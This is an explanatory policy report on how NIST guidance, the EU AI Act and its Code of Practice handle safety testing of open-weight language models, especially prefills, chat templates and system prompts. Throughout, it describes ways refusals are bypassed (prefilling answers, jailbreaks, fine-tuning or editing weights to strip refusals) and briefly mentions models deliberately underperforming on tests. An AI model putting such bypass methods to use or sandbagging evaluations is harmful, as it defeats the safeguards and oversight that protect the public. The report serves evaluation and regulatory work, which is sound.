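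Practice 4.1 also covers record-keeping. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2024 draft called for describing each evaluation in enough detail to reproduce it. The 2025 draft keeps that standard and adds examples of what to describe, including prompts and inference parameters (sampling settings such as temperature). Reproducing a test requires the system prompt and the chat template, so the standard implies recording both, but it doesn't require the developer to test with more than one of each. NIST later addressed evaluation settings in a separate draft, AI 800-2.

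One change between the drafts made the guidance less direct for open-weight developers. In 2024 the institute told evaluators to assess what an attacker could achieve with access to the weights and the ability to combine the model with other tools. In 2025 it replaced this with the list of methods. The list is more concrete, but the old wording described exactly the situation of someone who has downloaded a model, so a developer could have worked out the test conditions from it.

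### Safeguard tests at an attacker's level of access

In Practice 4.2, the institute recommends red-teaming the safeguards by giving a well-resourced team a clearly defined goal and seeing whether it can reach that goal in a realistic deployment context. The team should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would. An attacker may have very little information about a hosted model, but would have an open-weight model's weights and usually its chat template, which developers tend to publish with the weights. If the red team has less time or expertise than a likely attacker, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access or an easier task.

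NIST's most important recommendation for released weights is that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have, from limited API access to direct access to the code and parameters, and determine the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. A team might begin with ordinary messages, then use the system prompt and a prefill, and finally edit or retrain the weights. This order is only an illustration, because NIST names the two ends of the range but not the steps between them, such as system prompts and prefills.

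A search for the lowest level of access that gets a model to comply can also stop early. FAR.AI got DeepSeek-V4-Pro to comply with only a user's message. A red team with the same result could stop there, without learning how the model responds to a prefill. The result would be enough to show that a developer shouldn't rely on the refusals, but it would help much less with repairing them, because a fix for the successful message might leave the prefill working.

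NIST's 2025 draft added a suggestion to test a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a larger system. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards approximates what a determined attacker will end up with, and the test with safeguards covers the model as published. Tests of the developer's own product with its filters on are the least informative about the weights people download. The suggestion begins with "consider", as do many others in the document, so it doesn't commit developers to running any of these tests.

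Other changes to Practice 4.2 weakened it. Under the 2024 draft, a developer who wanted to justify a claim that attackers were unlikely to misuse the model had to verify that a capable red team had tried and failed. The 2025 draft only asks developers to evaluate whether a red team can succeed. The institute also shortened the list of what developers should document. The 2024 list included the results at each level of access and a summary of the red team's strategies, which would have shown whether anyone had used a prefill. The 2025 list has the team's goal, expertise, time and level of access, and a high-level summary of the results.

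As a result, the guidance sets a stricter record-keeping standard for capability tests than for safeguard tests. For open-weight models, safeguard tests seem to need the stricter standard, given how much a single prefill changed the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Practice 7.1 partly compensates by encouraging developers to publish their evaluation methods and results, including those for safeguards, in as much detail as public safety allows. A developer might reasonably withhold the wording of a prefill that works, but could still disclose that it had tried prefills and how often they succeeded.

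### Using the results to decide on release

Under Practice 5.1, developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. In Practice 5.2, NIST asks developers to base their assessment on the planned release, including how many people would gain access to the model and what level of access they would have, and to record that level for each deployment. A company that plans to publish weights can't answer these questions with a good score for its hosted product.

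Under Practice 5.3, a developer that can't adequately manage the remaining risk should decide whether to modify or delay the release. The 2024 draft was firmer here too, listing cancellation as an option and advising developers to increase access, for example by releasing weights, only once they had adequately managed the risk.

Practice 5.3 also introduces a margin of safety, a buffer between the developer's estimate of the risk and the risk that might actually follow. The institute suggests that the margin could allow for attackers learning new ways around the safeguards after release, and that it should be larger for severe or uncertain risks. Open weights seem to need a large margin, since the developer can't correct copies that people already have. But the institute sets no minimum and describes the margin as optional.

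According to Appendix B, a list of possible protections, developers have very few ways to withdraw weights or prevent further changes to them once they are widely available. The appendix suggests offering the model through a hosted service first and publishing the weights later. This would give the developer time to learn from real use, but only under the settings that the service allows. If the service rejects half-written answers (prefills), the developer can't learn from its use how the model would continue them. The developer would have to run its own prefill tests or let outside testers use prefills during the hosted stage.

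NIST said it revised the guidance to make it proportionate and useful for open-model developers, but some of the 2025 draft still seems written for hosted models. The chemical and biological appendix recommends API restrictions and user identity checks, neither of which applies to downloaded weights. It also discusses removing dangerous material from the training data, and warns that a malicious actor who steals the weights could later train the model on that material. Once the weights are public, a malicious actor could do this without stealing them.

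### Prefills, chat templates and system prompts

The 2025 draft, including its appendices and endnotes, does not mention prefills, chat templates or system prompts. A few passages come close, including one in the list of difficulties where the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that models trained to refuse will often comply if an adversary rewords the request or adds text to the prompt. The research it cites there is about adversarial prompting, so the added text is part of the user's message, not the start of the model's answer.

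The chemical and biological appendix comes closest to a general recommendation to vary the configuration. In it, NIST notes that the same evaluation can give different results under different configurations. It suggests measuring with diverse "model configurations" before release, documenting the differences and erring on the side of caution when results conflict. A developer following this advice might well try several system prompts and templates. But the passage concerns capability tests in one field, its main example is a change of tools, and NIST says only that organisations "can attempt" such measurements.

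The table applies the four readings to the 2025 draft.

| Condition | Relevant clause | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Practice 4.1: adjust prompts; describe tests so that others can reproduce them | Recording it is implied for capability tests; changing it is left open |
| Chat template | Practice 4.1: describe tests so that others can reproduce them | Recording it is implied for capability tests; changing it is left open |
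| Prefill | None | Left open |
| Raw completion | None | Left open |
| Adversarial prompting | Appendix D: simulate sophisticated jailbreaks | Named |
| Sampling settings | Practice 4.1: record inference parameters; Appendix D: share temperature and top-p | Recording them is named; changing them is left open |
| Number of attempts | Appendix D: share the number of runs; Appendix E: combine separate trials | Named |
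| Tools and scaffolding | Practice 4.1 and Appendices C, D and E | Named |
| Fine-tuning | Practice 4.1: maximise performance | Named for capability tests; left open for safeguard tests |
| Access to the weights | Practice 4.2: consider each level of access | Named |
| Model without safeguards | Practice 4.2: consider testing at different levels | Named |

The institute doesn't firmly recommend every condition that it names. None of the conditions is excluded.

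Practice 4.2 doesn't require a prefill test, although someone could argue that it implies one because any competent attacker with the weights would try a prefill. A developer could give its red team the weights, full information and a month to work, and the team could retrain the model and remove its refusals without ever trying a prefill. The developer could still truthfully claim to have followed the practice. The practice does require developers to consider what an attacker could do with the weights.

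### A developer who tests only its own chat interface

A hypothetical company has a 100-billion-parameter model with enough knowledge of biology to fall within the guidance. Its testers enter 1,000 harmful requests, including some well-known jailbreaks, into the company's chat website, which adds a system prompt about safety and filters the answers. None of the requests gets a harmful answer, so the company publishes the weights.

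The company has not followed Practice 4.1, because it measured refusals instead of how much biology the model could teach a determined user. Under Practice 4.2, its red team tested the model in the wrong deployment context. The people the company should worry about will run the model on their own machines, with more information and access than the red team had. When the red team failed through the chat website, the company should have considered giving it higher levels of access, up to the model's parameters.

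The company has also gone against Practice 5.1, because its evidence is about the model combined with a system prompt and filter. The filter may have blocked most of the harmful answers, and it isn't included in the download. The company should have noticed this from Practice 5.2, which covers the level of access the planned release would give.

The company could defend itself on other points by claiming that it considered a test without safeguards, a margin of safety and a staged release, and decided that none was necessary. The guidance makes no recommendation about prefills or templates, so the company hasn't broken one. If it had followed Practices 4.1 and 4.2, someone on the red team would probably have tried a prefill, though following them wouldn't have guaranteed this.

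NIST has no power to fine a developer for ignoring its voluntary guidance, and it describes its practices as suggestions that won't suit every case. Developers may use other methods, in which case NIST asks them to explain in writing why these work at least as well, though the explanation is also voluntary. If the company in this example published the recommended documents, regulators and customers could see that its red team had access only to a chat website and draw their own conclusions. A law or contract could make compliance mandatory, but this company has no such obligation.

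### What commenters asked for

Several research and advocacy groups wanted more demanding or more precise testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, responded to the 2024 draft by suggesting fuller guidance on capability elicitation and robust safeguards. It got much of what it wanted on elicitation. The cyber appendix has a section on elicitation and cites METR's guidelines for the advice on development sets, although the main text still covers elicitation in only a sentence or two. The institute also added the warning about brittle safeguards and the suggestion to test with and without them, but it didn't add a method for measuring how robust they are.

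The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in its response to the 2024 draft that evaluators measure a model's abilities both in absolute terms and with particular scaffolding and tools. The 2025 draft largely meets this request. Its appendix on measurement distinguishes plain questions from questions that the model answers with tools, and the chemical and biological appendix recommends reporting which tools the model had. IAPS also wanted more uses for red teams before release, but the 2025 draft made only modest changes on this point.

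Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) responded to the draft in a paper with the same title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They asked, among other things, for developers to validate their evaluations and risk estimates. NIST partly met this request by recommending that developers compare test results with what happened when similar models were in use.

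Schuett and colleagues also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific deployment context. The 2025 draft doesn't adopt the term, though it asks developers to document the basis for a release decision. A full safety case could have made a practical difference for open weights, because the developer would have had to argue that the model was safe as a download, and a test of the chat website would clearly not have been enough to show that.

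Their request for a clearer scope went largely unmet. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, and found it hard to tell which counted as dual-use, but NIST kept the same definition. They also asked NIST to treat open-model developers differently, which it tried to do. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations too.

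The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, commented on both drafts, the first jointly with a research institute (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). It called the second draft a marked improvement and asked that red teams include independent experts and that independent evaluators get access before deployment. In 2024, NIST had advised developers to rely on meaningfully independent outside experts for red teams, but in 2025 it made independence one of several factors to consider.

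CDT also warned that vague documentation often fails to serve its purpose, and asked the institute to explain what each recommended document is for. The same point applies to prompts and templates, though CDT didn't discuss them. If the purpose of a red-team report is to let outsiders judge whether refusals will hold after a download, the report has to state the configurations the team tried. CDT was commenting on the latest draft, so only a later version of the guidance could respond.

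## What do the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require?

The EU AI Act requires testing only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The provider, meaning whoever develops the model and makes it available in the EU, must do this testing. The hypothetical company that tested only its own chat website could ignore NIST's guidance without penalty, but it might be fined in the EU if its model is in this category. A voluntary Code of Practice describes the testing in far more detail than the Act does.

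### Which models the testing duty covers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications), according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the company trained its 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, and the presumption doesn't apply. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate rises to 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

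The estimate counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, and many large open-weight models use a small fraction of their parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token could train on 20 trillion tokens and stay below half the threshold.

The duty can also apply to a model below the threshold. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, Article 51 also classifies a model as having systemic risk if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't present one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Low scores caused by refusals would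 be poor evidence for that.

The threshold probably covers more models than the Code's drafters expected. They assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties at any time, but *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimates that about 33 models were above the threshold in July 2025.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove the testing duty. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2), quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, frees providers from writing technical documentation and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. It applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Some open-weight models don't qualify. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a licence fails if it bans commercial use or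 requires a further licence above a certain number of users.

Lawmakers gave their reason in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, openness justifies exceptions to transparency requirements, but it isn't a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's other duties. This makes sense for testing, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce what a malicious user can do with it. Publication can replace some paperwork, since outsiders can learn a good deal about a model from its weights.

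Providers of exempt open-source models must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, as the accountancy firm BDO explains in *Navigating the AI Act*. Neither duty involves safety testing, so a developer can publish a small open-weight model without testing it under any configuration.

For a model above the threshold, the testing duty applies even if the developer only uploads the weights for others to run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a first release by download as placing a model on the market. It also explains that not every fine-tune creates a new model. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result may therefore have no duty to test it, in which case the original provider's tests would be the only ones required.

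### The duty in the Act itself

*Article 55*, in the copy of the Act hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks.

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify which configurations to test. A provider that ran a thousand jailbreak prompts against the default setup could truthfully claim to have done adversarial testing. The article calls for "standardised" protocols, but the Act doesn't supply one that fixes the settings. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard covers these duties. Those who follow neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

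CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity" (CSET, 2025). Article 55 uses that phrase only for harmonised standards, so the Commission can still ask whether a signatory's tests met the Code.

Section 2 of the Act's *Annex XI* (Future of Life Institute) also requires providers to document their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including their criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing and any fine-tuning. A provider could meet these requirements by describing its red team, questions and scoring, without stating which chat template it used or whether it prefilled the start of any answers.

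Section 1 of the same annex includes the "format of inputs and outputs". This could cover a chat model's template, which is the format of its input. But the entry appears next to examples of modality such as text and images, so a provider could fill it in with "text". Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from Section 1.

### Capability tests under the Code

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to always assessing four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber attacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation.

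Measure 3.2, the general testing clause, commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art, and to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as fixed benchmarks. Signatories must also use information from outside sources when they design the tests, and Measure 3.1 suggests finding it through literature reviews and web searches. Any competent literature review in late 2026 would find FAR.AI's work on prefilling, so a provider that left prefilling out of its tests would have trouble explaining how the review had informed them.

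Appendix 3.2, on capability elicitation, requires signatories to minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or clearer prompts, or by fine-tuning it. They must also try to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. The appendix sets two minimum conditions.

The Code's appendix requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. For downloaded weights, testers can't rely on the developer's default configuration, because every plausible actor can change it. How much more they must do depends on the scenario, which the provider writes. If the misuse actor is a student with a laptop, testers might need to try well-known jailbreaks, a prefill and an uncensored copy of an earlier model. A scenario involving a well-funded laboratory would require retraining like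 OpenAI's on gpt-oss. The separate duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation should stop a provider from choosing a weak misuse actor to save work, but the appendix doesn't specify the actor's budget, team size or deadline.

The Code's most precise description of an attacker is in its clauses on protecting weights from theft, which define an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Those clauses stop applying once the provider publishes the weights, so the description does not apply to an open-weight model after release.

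The other minimum condition is that tests match the expected use context, including the software and tools around the model. Providers must consider products planned for the model and products already built on similar ones, if they know of them and can't rule out similar use. Providers of open weights can rule out very little, so if coding companies routinely put such models inside agents with their own system prompts and tools, a test in a bare chat window wouldn't match how people will use the model.

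The Code's definition of "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. Some developers publish a base model, which has had no refusal training, alongside the chat version. Under this definition, they can't treat the chat version as the whole release.

### Safeguard tests under the Code

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the provider plans to release and distribute the model. The Code thus treats fine-tuning as an attack on safeguards as well as a way to raise capability scores, which is its only role in NIST's draft. The attack case is much closer to the situation of someone who has the weights.

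Because the measure refers to the release strategy, the protections that count depend on how the model is released. The measure's examples include refusal training, holding back the weights at first, and filters on inputs and outputs, which don't come with downloaded weights.

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test that safeguard, including under adversarial pressure. It must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider how far people have already circumvented or disabled the safeguard, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The last two considerations make it harder to rely on refusals in open-weight models, because people have often circumvented them and the provider can't repair them after release.

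Testing under adversarial pressure is compulsory, because the Glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. Fine-tuning and jailbreaking follow "e.g.", so they are only examples of such pressure, and it's arguable whether either is required. A provider of a hosted model might reasonably skip fine-tuning attacks if customers can't fine-tune it. For published weights, it's hard to see how a provider could skip them and still claim to have taken the release strategy into account.

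### What testers receive and what providers report

Under Appendix 3.4, testers must get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that means its raw outputs and internal values, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful without refusing. They must also get relevant information, including the system prompt, and enough time. The appendix describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Providers must give testers enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that would artificially lower capability scores. Independent outside testers get the same kind of access under Appendix 3.5, unless the provider has searched for qualified testers and found none, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

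Providers then send the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 calls for the report to include the system prompt, the topics on which the model should refuse, and how it should rank conflicting instructions. The measure seems to have been written for hosted products, because it refers to "the" system prompt. An open-weight provider can report the system prompt it recommends, but the Office will learn little from it about the thousands that users will write.

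Measure 7.3 is more useful because it requires providers to describe how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions and settings. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. Readers of such a report should be able to tell whether a low score reflects weak ability or frequent refusals.

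The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples will show the template and any prefill if the provider logs the complete string that the model received, but not if it logs only the user's messages. Five samples will also usually miss rare failures. If 2 percent of answers were harmful, five random samples would contain no harmful answers about 90 percent of the time (0.98^5).

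The public will see much less, because under Measure 10.2 providers publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. A company choosing an open-weight model may never learn which configurations the model's provider tested.

### Prefills, templates and the other conditions

"Prefill" and "template" do not appear in the Safety and Security chapter, its appendices or its Glossary. "System prompt" appears in Measure 7.1, Appendix 3.4 and the Glossary, always as something to disclose or define. No clause directs providers to change the system prompt.

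The Code's Glossary comes closest to requiring tests in more than one configuration. It lists rerunning an evaluation under different conditions and varying the strength of prompts and safeguards as ways to show internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting. These are examples, and a provider could choose others, such as larger samples. Appendix 3.1 does require results that others can reproduce under the same conditions, and for that they would need the template, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

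| Condition | Relevant clause | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Measure 7.1 and Appendix 3.4: disclose it; Appendix 3.2: match expected use | Disclosing it is named; changing it is left open |
| Chat template | Appendix 3.1: reproducible results | Recording it is implied; changing it is left open |
| Prefill | Appendix 3.3: state-of-the-art tests of safeguards | Implied if the case for releasing weights depends on refusals; otherwise left open |
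| Raw completion | None | Left open |
| Adversarial prompting | Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3: jailbreaking | Named |
| Sampling settings | Appendix 3.1: reproducible results | Recording them is implied; changing them is left open |
| Number of attempts | Appendix 3.1: reproducible results; Appendix 3.2: adapt computing time and rate limits | Recording it is implied; any particular number is left open |
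| Tools and scaffolding | Appendix 3.2: match expected use | Named |
| Fine-tuning | Appendix 3.2; Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 | Named for capability tests and safeguard tests |
| Access to model internals | Appendix 3.4: raw outputs and internal values | Named, where appropriate |
| Model without safeguards | Appendix 3.4 and Measure 7.3 | Named, where appropriate |

The chapter does not exclude any of these conditions. The interpretation for prefills is the most open to dispute because it depends on what "state of the art" means.

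### When a published attack becomes a required test

The Glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Providers therefore can't keep the standard low by all neglecting the same test. If researchers publish a better way to attack safeguards, the standard can rise before any company adopts the method and without a change to the Code.

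Appendix 3.3 can be read as requiring providers that depend on refusals to test them with prefills. It calls for state-of-the-art techniques, and prefills have been a well-documented way to attack refusals since Struppek and colleagues published their tests in February 2026. A safeguard test that omits them is therefore no longer at the forefront of research and doesn't meet the requirement. The chapter's ninth recital supports this reading, because signatories agree there to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, given how quickly AI is developing.

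The argument is weaker for altered templates because published research doesn't identify one change that a competent tester would be expected to try. The clause that covers prefills therefore leaves most template changes to the provider's judgment.

The argument has limits even for prefills, because a provider might reply that it had already run a more powerful fine-tuning attack. If that attack removed the refusals, a prefill test would add little. If the refusals survived, the reply is weak, because a model that resists fine-tuning can still fail against other attacks, as SEAM did against direct edits.

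The Glossary also doesn't specify how soon a new paper becomes part of the state of the art, or whether one paper is enough. It would be unreasonable to fault a provider for missing an attack that appeared the week before release, but the provider has much less excuse if the attack appeared nine months earlier and has been tested on 50 models. A new attack can also matter after release, because Measure 7.6 treats a material improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason to update the Model Report.

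The clause also doesn't specify which prefill to use. If a provider tried only a weak, generic one, the AI Office would have to argue that this fell short of the state of the art.

The argument is weaker still for companies that haven't signed the Code. Article 55 calls for protocols and tools that are "standardised" as well as "reflecting the state of the art", and a recent attack from a research paper usually isn't standardised. The Commission could use the Code as a benchmark when judging whether a non-signatory's methods are adequate, but the company could dispute the Glossary's definition itself as well as how it is applied.

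### Two cases for release

Suppose two signatories want to publish the weights of models above the compute threshold. Each has decided that a score of 50 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge would make the risk unacceptable without effective safeguards. Under Measure 4.1, providers set these limits themselves, but they must justify them and add a safety margin.

The first provider argues that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The model scores 15 percent under the default configuration, mostly because it refuses. It scores 30 percent once the testers remove the refusals, and 36 percent after they retrain it on biology and give it search tools. The provider adds 10 points for what a determined attacker might still gain, for a total of 46 percent, just under the limit.

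Most of this provider's work falls under Appendix 3.2, where it has to show that the 36 percent is close to the most a relevant attacker could get and that 10 points is a sensible margin. Its case doesn't depend on refusals, so Appendix 3.3 requires little testing of them. Even a prefill that bypassed refusals on every request wouldn't affect the argument about biological weapons. Reporting only the 15 percent would badly mislead the AI Office.

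The second provider's model scores 70 percent without refusals. The provider has to do the same capability testing to find this out, then show that the refusals will keep people from using the ability. Appendix 3.3 now applies in full, so the provider must test the refusals against jailbreaks, prefills, direct edits to the weights and fine-tuning, because people with the weights can do all of these.

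A provider that relies on the model's existing refusals will probably not satisfy Measure 5.1 of the Code, which calls for safeguards robust enough for the planned form of release, because refusals rarely survive determined retraining. Even if the provider's risk scenario involves only novices who can't retrain a model, those novices can still copy a prefill or download an uncensored version, so the safeguards would have to hold up against both.

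If they don't, the provider can't proceed under Measure 4.2 until it has made the risk acceptable. It could offer the model only as a hosted service, where filters and account checks would count as safeguards. It could also try to reduce the dangerous ability and then make the first provider's argument. The Code doesn't ban open weights for capable models, but if it is applied honestly, a model's refusals are a very poor justification for publishing its weights.

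A provider might use both arguments for the same release, relying on low capability for biological risk and on refusals for manipulation risk. It would then need thorough elicitation for both risks, but deep safeguard testing only for manipulation.

### Ways to do less

Under Measure 1.2, providers run quick evaluations at chosen points during development, and these needn't meet the standards of Appendix 3. But the same measure requires the full process before a new model goes on the market. Providers can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

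A larger exemption covers "similarly safe or safer" models. The provider compares the new model with a reference model that either completed the full process or was on the market before the Code's publication. The new model must score no higher on lightweight capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to arrange an independent evaluation or give outside testers free access after release, but it must still run its own tests.

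The benchmarks in that comparison measure capability, not refusals. An older model may never have been given a prefill test, and if the new one hasn't either, the provider will know of no difference between them. The conditions also don't directly mention how each model was released. The Code lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as sources of risk. If the reference is a hosted model and the provider plans to publish the weights of a similar one, it should therefore recognise a new scenario and lose the exemption, but it might not do so if it is eager to keep the exemption.

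Releasing a model in stages creates a less obvious gap. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro before the planned release of its weights, and a signatory could do the same. A model is placed on the market only once, when it first becomes available. If the weights follow later, the provider's duty under Measure 7.6 depends on whether the model's use or "affordances" have changed materially. Publishing the weights surely changes what people can do with the model, so the provider would have to update its assessment. But the measure requires the update to come before the change only for a "deliberate change to a model", and a provider could argue that the weights are the same ones it had been hosting. The better reading is that testing should come before publication, since Measure 4.2 makes every decision to offer a model depend on acceptable risk, but the Code would need one more sentence to settle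 the point.

Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Which open-weight developers have signed

OpenAI and the French company Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, had signed the Code of Practice by mid-July 2025, according to Soder and Prović. CSET reported that month that Anthropic and Google, which publishes the Gemma models, had voiced support, while Meta, the developer of Llama, had said it would not sign. Neither source names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or any other Chinese developer among the early signatories or supporters.

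Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If their models have systemic risk and are available for download in the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to them whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. Companies that don't sign have no commitment to the Code's detailed clauses on fine-tuning attacks, outside testers and system prompts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

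The Commission has so far used its new powers mainly to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators. Of the reported questions, this is the most closely related to test conditions. Others concerned model theft, monitoring after release and copyright.

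Later requests followed incidents involving hosted models and agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies in November how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. None of these reports mentions a fine, an order to retest an open-weight model, or guidance on prefills, templates or system prompts.

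Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company for breaking the underlying rules, giving a misleading answer or refusing access. Recalling open weights would only stop the provider from distributing more copies, so the threat of a recall is most useful before publication.

The Office also has limited means of checking what providers tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Safety unit.

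If a provider claims that its open-weight model reliably refuses harmful requests, the AI Office can download the model and repeat the test with a prefill, without requesting access as it would for a hosted model. Checking a claim of low capability would require much more time and expertise, and probably the provider's own version of the model without refusals.

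## Do guidelines on running evaluations fix the configuration, and what do government testers do?

The EU's Code of Practice and NIST's misuse-risk draft leave most test settings to the evaluator. Two documents from 2026 advise evaluators directly. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software grades. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in a best-practice document in July 2026. Both recommend that evaluators choose settings that suit the test's purpose and record them. Neither prescribes a set of configurations for open-weight models. CAISI has mostly tested such models under the settings their developers recommend.

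### NIST AI 800-2

CAISI released the draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and aims them at technical staff who develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. NIST doesn't appear to have finished the document by July, when the International Network still linked to the initial draft.

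Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, reviews each practice in the draft. CAISI gives four principles for designing a test: comparability between models, external validity (test conditions that resemble real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (NIST's term for capability elicitation). CAISI also emphasises documenting the settings, including the number of trials per question, which it treats mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty.

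The draft discusses how much results depend on the wording of prompts, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format. Suppose a model scores 80 percent, with a margin of error of 2 points, under one format but would have scored 70 percent under another. The margin covers random variation in the choice of questions and in the model's sampling, but not the choice of format, so a reader who sees only the first result could think it far more precise than it is.

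CAISI focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness, which its glossary defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. A refusal rate that holds when someone swaps the chat template would fit that definition. However, Princeton's account mentions no practice on refusals, safeguards or chat templates. It might have left one out because it is a comment about reliability, but in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asks CAISI to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field of evaluation, which suggests that the draft doesn't do so.

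The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped with technical faults such as timeouts, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers asked CAISI to add reliability as a fifth principle, with several runs per task and deliberate changes to prompts, data formats and infrastructure. This would make varied configurations part of ordinary benchmarking. But the researchers were concerned with everyday variation, so an evaluator could follow their advice without trying to bypass a model's refusals.

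A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), leaves even more to the evaluator. The draft, which was open for comment until October 6, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. NIST wants the method to suit everything from statistical models to agents, so a fixed list of system prompts or prefills would fit it poorly.

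### The same prompt or the best prompt

A tester would normally use the same prompt for every model when ranking ten of them. But a prompt that suits one model can lower another's performance, so a tester who wants to find out the most each model can do would look for the best prompt for each one.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks. The prompt calls for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That drop is larger than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst models on one of the benchmarks, SMT 2025, where GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and the other four models scored between 95.0 and 98.7 percent.

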